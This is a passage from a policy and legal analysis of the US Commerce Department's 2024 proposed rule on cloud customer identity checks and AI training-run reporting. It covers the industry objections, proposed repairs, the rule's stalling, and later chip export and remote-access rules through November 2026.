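Providers also objected that they could not tell which models they would have to report. CDT (2024) thought the definition, which mentioned deception and disinformation, would cover almost every model that generates text or images. Feldgoise and Dohmen believed it would cover most recent language models because they can write computer code. SIIA noted that the proposal defined "training" as any process by which a model learns from data, which might include fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model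 for a particular task. SIIA also objected that the proposal counted any transaction that "could result" in training, since almost any purchase of computing power could.

On their own, those definitions are as broad as the critics said, but Commerce planned to narrow them with technical conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security said these might include a minimum amount of computation. If that minimum had been high, the rule would have covered very few customers.

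Commerce planned to set the conditions later, in what it called interpretive rules. A US agency must normally publish a draft of a new rule and consider public comments, but it may skip that step when it only interprets an existing rule. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that this exception did not apply. It cited *Catholic Health Initiatives v. Sebelius*, a federal appeals court decision under which the text being interpreted must compel or logically justify the interpretation. The phrase "technical parameters of concern" does not compel or logically justify a specific figure such as 10<sup>26</sup>.

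This is a strong argument, and Commerce's own wording supports it. The preamble described the future conditions as "binding", although interpretive rules do not have the force of law on their own. Commerce had a fair reason to want to move quickly, because AI was changing fast. It also asked for comments on the definition and the process for updating it, but companies could not comment on a threshold that did not exist yet.

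NetChoice (2024) complained more broadly that the technical conditions might amount to "a de facto approval process" and discourage AI research, which overstates the proposal. A provider would have had to report a training run within 15 days, but nobody would have needed permission to start one. NetChoice wanted providers to report known or suspected malicious activity instead, whether or not it involved AI. Such reports would have been more relevant to cyberattacks, but the government would have learned nothing from them about a large model before someone misused it.

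### The Stored Communications Act

The most serious legal objection was that the proposal conflicted with the Stored Communications Act. The act covers companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public, and CDT pointed out that this closely matches Commerce's definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

According to BSA, the government would need a subpoena to get the names, addresses and payment details in the proposed report. It would need a court order for other records, which could include the dates and size of a training run, and a warrant for anything that revealed the contents of a communication. The proposal did not provide for subpoenas, court orders or warrants.

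The act's exceptions are narrow. The emergency exception requires a danger of death or serious injury, which an ordinary training run does not present. The consent exception would have helped only if providers had obtained consent, which the proposal did not tell them to do. Commerce might have relied on its emergency economic powers instead, but CDT argued that a general grant of power cannot override a detailed law on the same subject. It cited an article by Robert Litt, a former general counsel of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and Richard Salgado, who had worked on law enforcement and information security at Google.

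CDT supported the goal of the proposed rule, so its agreement with the trade associations makes the objection more credible. But CDT saw no conflict between the act and the CIP records, because the act restricts what providers disclose, not what they keep. SIIA disagreed about one part of those records. It argued that logging customers' internet addresses would amount to using a pen register (a device that records whom someone contacts), which is illegal without a court order. This argument is harder to accept, because hosting companies can already see where their customers log in from.

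CDT wanted Commerce to drop the training reports or apply them only to companies outside the act. The government could still have demanded records with a subpoena in a criminal investigation, or with a national security letter in a terrorism or espionage case. But investigators use those tools when they already have a case, so the tools would not have given Commerce a routine list of large training runs.

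### Proposed repairs

BSA and SIIA both asked Commerce to split the proposal into separate rules for identity checks and training reports. A public notice and the NSTAC study had already covered the identity checks, but not the training reports. Separate rules would have given Commerce time to publish a threshold for the reports and take comments on it.

BSA suggested setting the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Feldgoise and Dohmen did not endorse a number, but they agreed that a limit based on computation, though imperfect, was probably the best option. Commerce would have had to keep adjusting it. Officials would have received more reports than they could review if the limit was too low, and missed smaller models with worrying abilities if it was too high. Developers were already working to train models with less computation.

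BSA also proposed that foreign customers report their own large training runs to the US government, with providers checking only that they had done so. This was the most promising of the proposed changes. Customers may disclose their own records, so this would have avoided most of the conflict with the Stored Communications Act, and providers would not have had to describe work they could not see.

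The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted providers to be able to rely on a customer's certification that its model did not meet the technical conditions. That fits badly with the industry's argument against identity checks, that attackers lie. A developer that meant to build a tool for cyberattacks would presumably lie on this form too. Certification would have been more useful if providers had to compare it with the customer's bill and ask about any mismatch.

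The U.S. Chamber of Commerce suggested limiting the training reports to customers from countries of concern. The reports would then have depended on the identity checks, because a developer in one of those countries could have rented computing power through a company elsewhere.

Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted to start with the identity checks and delay the training reports until allies had agreed to adopt similar rules. They warned that allied governments would otherwise object to the US government receiving their companies' secrets, and that developers would move to providers that did not have to report. BSA proposed that each developer report its computation to its own government, and that the governments exchange the information.

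## What became of the proposed rule?

The proposed rule never took effect, so providers never had to check customers' identities or report training runs under it. There is no sign that Commerce had finalized or formally withdrawn it by December 2026. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports in January 2025. He issued the order behind the identity checks himself, and it probably still stands. Since the revocation, the government has tried to control access to computing power mainly through its export rules for AI chips.

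### The rulemaking after April 2024

President Biden left office less than nine months after the comment period closed. Before issuing a final rule, Commerce would have had to send it to the White House budget office for review. That office spent five months reviewing the proposal, from 16 August 2023 to 19 January 2024, according to Chemical Facility Security News, a blog that recorded each earlier step of the rulemaking. The blog has no entry for a final-rule review, which is weak evidence that Commerce never submitted a final rule.

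The Department of Commerce's plans suggest that the rule was a low priority by late 2024. Its *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2025, written under Biden, lists four priorities for the Bureau of Industry and Security: restrictions on Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars, export controls on machines that make peptides, and two sets of controls concerning foreign military, intelligence and security users. The fiscal year 2026 statement, written under Trump, lists three: new export rules for AI, copper tariffs and looser controls on drones. Neither includes identity checks for cloud customers. But the statements cover only the most important planned rules, so Commerce could still have been working on this one without listing it.

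Other records don't settle the question either. AGORA's entry, based on a copy from 18 March 2025, still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reviewed Commerce's spring 2025 regulatory agenda in *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket* and did not list the rule among the upcoming, completed or withdrawn items. However, the firm covered only rules that affect international trade and may have considered this one outside its subject. It did list a planned rule on cloud services, but that rule concerned providers controlled by foreign adversaries, not the customers of American providers.

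### The two executive orders

Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office. This removed the instruction to require training reports and the order's interim threshold, but it did not cancel the proposal.

Commerce would now need another legal basis for the reports. Executive Order 13984 is a poor fit because it does not provide for reports on what customers compute. Commerce might cite section 7, which, as Chemical Facility Security News noted, lets it make whatever rules are necessary for the order's purposes. But those purposes concern malicious hacking, and a court might well find that training a large model is not closely enough connected to it.

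The identity checks are in a stronger position. Biden did not include Executive Order 13984 among the Trump orders he revoked on taking office, and there is no sign that Trump has revoked it since. The order depends on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, which the United States first declared in 2015, as ITIF noted. The emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and Trump and Biden have both done so. Commerce could still require identity checks while the order and the emergency remain in force.

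Commerce would face some obstacles if it tried to finalize the rule. Under Trump's Executive Order 14192, an agency may not issue a regulation that is missing from the latest published agenda unless the White House budget director approves it in writing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations*. The order exempts national security regulations, so Commerce might avoid this restriction. A more practical problem is that the comments are more than two and a half years old. Commerce would also have to remove the training reports, so publishing a new proposal would be safer. A new proposal without those reports would amount to the split that BSA and SIIA asked for.

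### From customer checks to chip controls

On 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, Commerce published a rule now known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It tightened export controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expanded a program under which the government vets data centers before they receive chips.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, wrote in *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* that Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced chips in foreign data centers when they could not buy them. The vetting scheme would have closed off most of that business, though smaller quantities could still have reached them through third-party companies in the rule's middle tier of countries. Under the scheme, the government would have checked data center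 operators before they obtained chips, whereas the 2024 proposal would have made American providers check the customers using machines they already ran.

Parts of the AI Diffusion Rule were due to apply from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it (Thompson Hine, *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Industry and allied governments had objected to the rule. In February, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had publicly urged the new administration to drop the limits on chips for middle-tier countries.

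Commerce issued guidance on cloud access at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, a company may need a license to supply advanced chips or support to a cloud provider if it knows that the provider will use them to train AI models for a party based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Commerce was concerned about training that could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. It recommended that exporters check a customer's address, date of incorporation and intended use of the chips, and ask the data center for a written attestation, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*.

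This guidance recommended that the cloud provider's suppliers carry out checks, and it required no reports on training runs. But a supplier that ignored a warning sign risked enforcement, much as a cloud provider would have under the 2024 proposal, which defined knowledge broadly.

In January 2026, Commerce stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 chips and their equivalents to China, and began to decide case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In March, it withdrew a draft rule, separate from the 2024 proposal, that would have required permits for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

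Members of Congress also proposed bills on cloud access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but it does not appear to have become law. It would let Commerce apply export controls to remote use of controlled technology, and Commerce would then have to decide whom to check. In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to Commerce (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026).

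The Cloud Security Act is much milder than the 2024 proposal. Providers would not have to identify anyone, and reports would be based on suspicion rather than the size of a training run. Gottheimer said the bill would give companies "the legal clarity they need" to report, which seems to address the problem that the Center for Democracy & Technology and BSA had raised about the Stored Communications Act. The bill is also close to what NetChoice had wanted instead of training reports. There is no sign that Congress has passed it.

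### The November 2026 rule

The measure closest to the 2024 proposal took effect on 19 November 2026. Commerce issued it as an interim final rule, which applies immediately while the public comments. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. It is separate from the 2024 proposal. It has its own identification number and amends the export regulations, whereas the proposal would have changed a different part of Commerce's rules.

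An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Data center operators and chip exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. An operator that already has its chips needs a license before it starts serving such companies on that scale. An operator that was already serving them on that scale before publication has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a license. The requirement does not apply to the recommendation systems of online retailers and social media companies.

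Unlike the 2024 proposal, the new rule sets a numerical threshold. It is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so 750 such chips reach the threshold. Running at 40 percent of full speed, they would need more than ten years to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations in Biden's order. The new rule therefore covers much smaller customers than the test in that order would have.

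The threshold is also easier to apply because it depends on how much capacity the data center provides, so the operator does not have to work out whether the customer is training a model. Capacity in several data centers is added together if they are networked to work as one, which would catch some attempts to stay below the limit by splitting the work. But a company could apparently still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators.

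The biggest difference is where the duties apply. The 2024 proposal covered US providers but not their foreign subsidiaries, while the new rule is aimed at data centers abroad, including any that American companies run. The new rule does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Virginia, because no chip leaves the country. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that Commerce took the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet is not in itself an export. The new rule narrows that exception but keeps it. There is still no equivalent to the core of the 2024 proposal, which was identity checks on foreign customers of servers in the United States.

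The rule also gives American companies some favorable treatment. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts shipments to companies with US headquarters if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The hyperscalers could use that exemption for their own data centers in those countries. AWS, Microsoft and Google do not appear to have published positions on the rule. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

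### Did the objections stop the rule?

Commerce does not appear to have explained why it never finished the 2024 rule. The rule stalled after cloud providers objected, but other things happened in between, and the timing alone does not show that the industry stopped it.

Ordinary slowness could account for much of the delay under Biden. Commerce took 27 months to go from the end of its first comment period to the January 2024 proposal. The second period drew more than twenty times as many submissions, and an agency must answer the significant ones when it issues a final rule. At its earlier pace, Commerce was unlikely to finish before January 2025.

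But the same bureau could work faster. It proposed its rule on connected cars in September 2024 and finalized it the following January. It also completed the AI Diffusion Rule in Biden's last week in office. Officials evidently gave the cloud proposal a lower priority.

The objections may have contributed to the delay. The most plausible explanation is that Commerce could not have answered the complaints about the missing threshold and the Stored Communications Act without rewriting the reporting requirement for AI training, and a new threshold would probably have required another round of comments. No public document confirms this, and it is equally possible that officials decided chip export controls were a better way to keep computing power from Chinese companies.

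The change of administration explains the end of the training reports fairly well, because Trump revoked their mandate. It explains less about the identity checks, which Trump himself had ordered. His administration has favored deregulation, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the bureau as relatively inactive for most of his first year and a half back in office, amid staff turnover and a long government shutdown. Those conditions would have slowed any rule, and it is not clear from them whether anyone decided to abandon this one.

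Later measures resemble some of the industry's requests. The November 2026 rule has a numerical threshold and concentrates on customers from countries of concern, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had wanted. But a rule meant to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies would have focused on those customers anyway. The government also doesn't seem to have deferred much to the industry in making the rule. The bureau said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Companies could formally comment only after the rule took effect.
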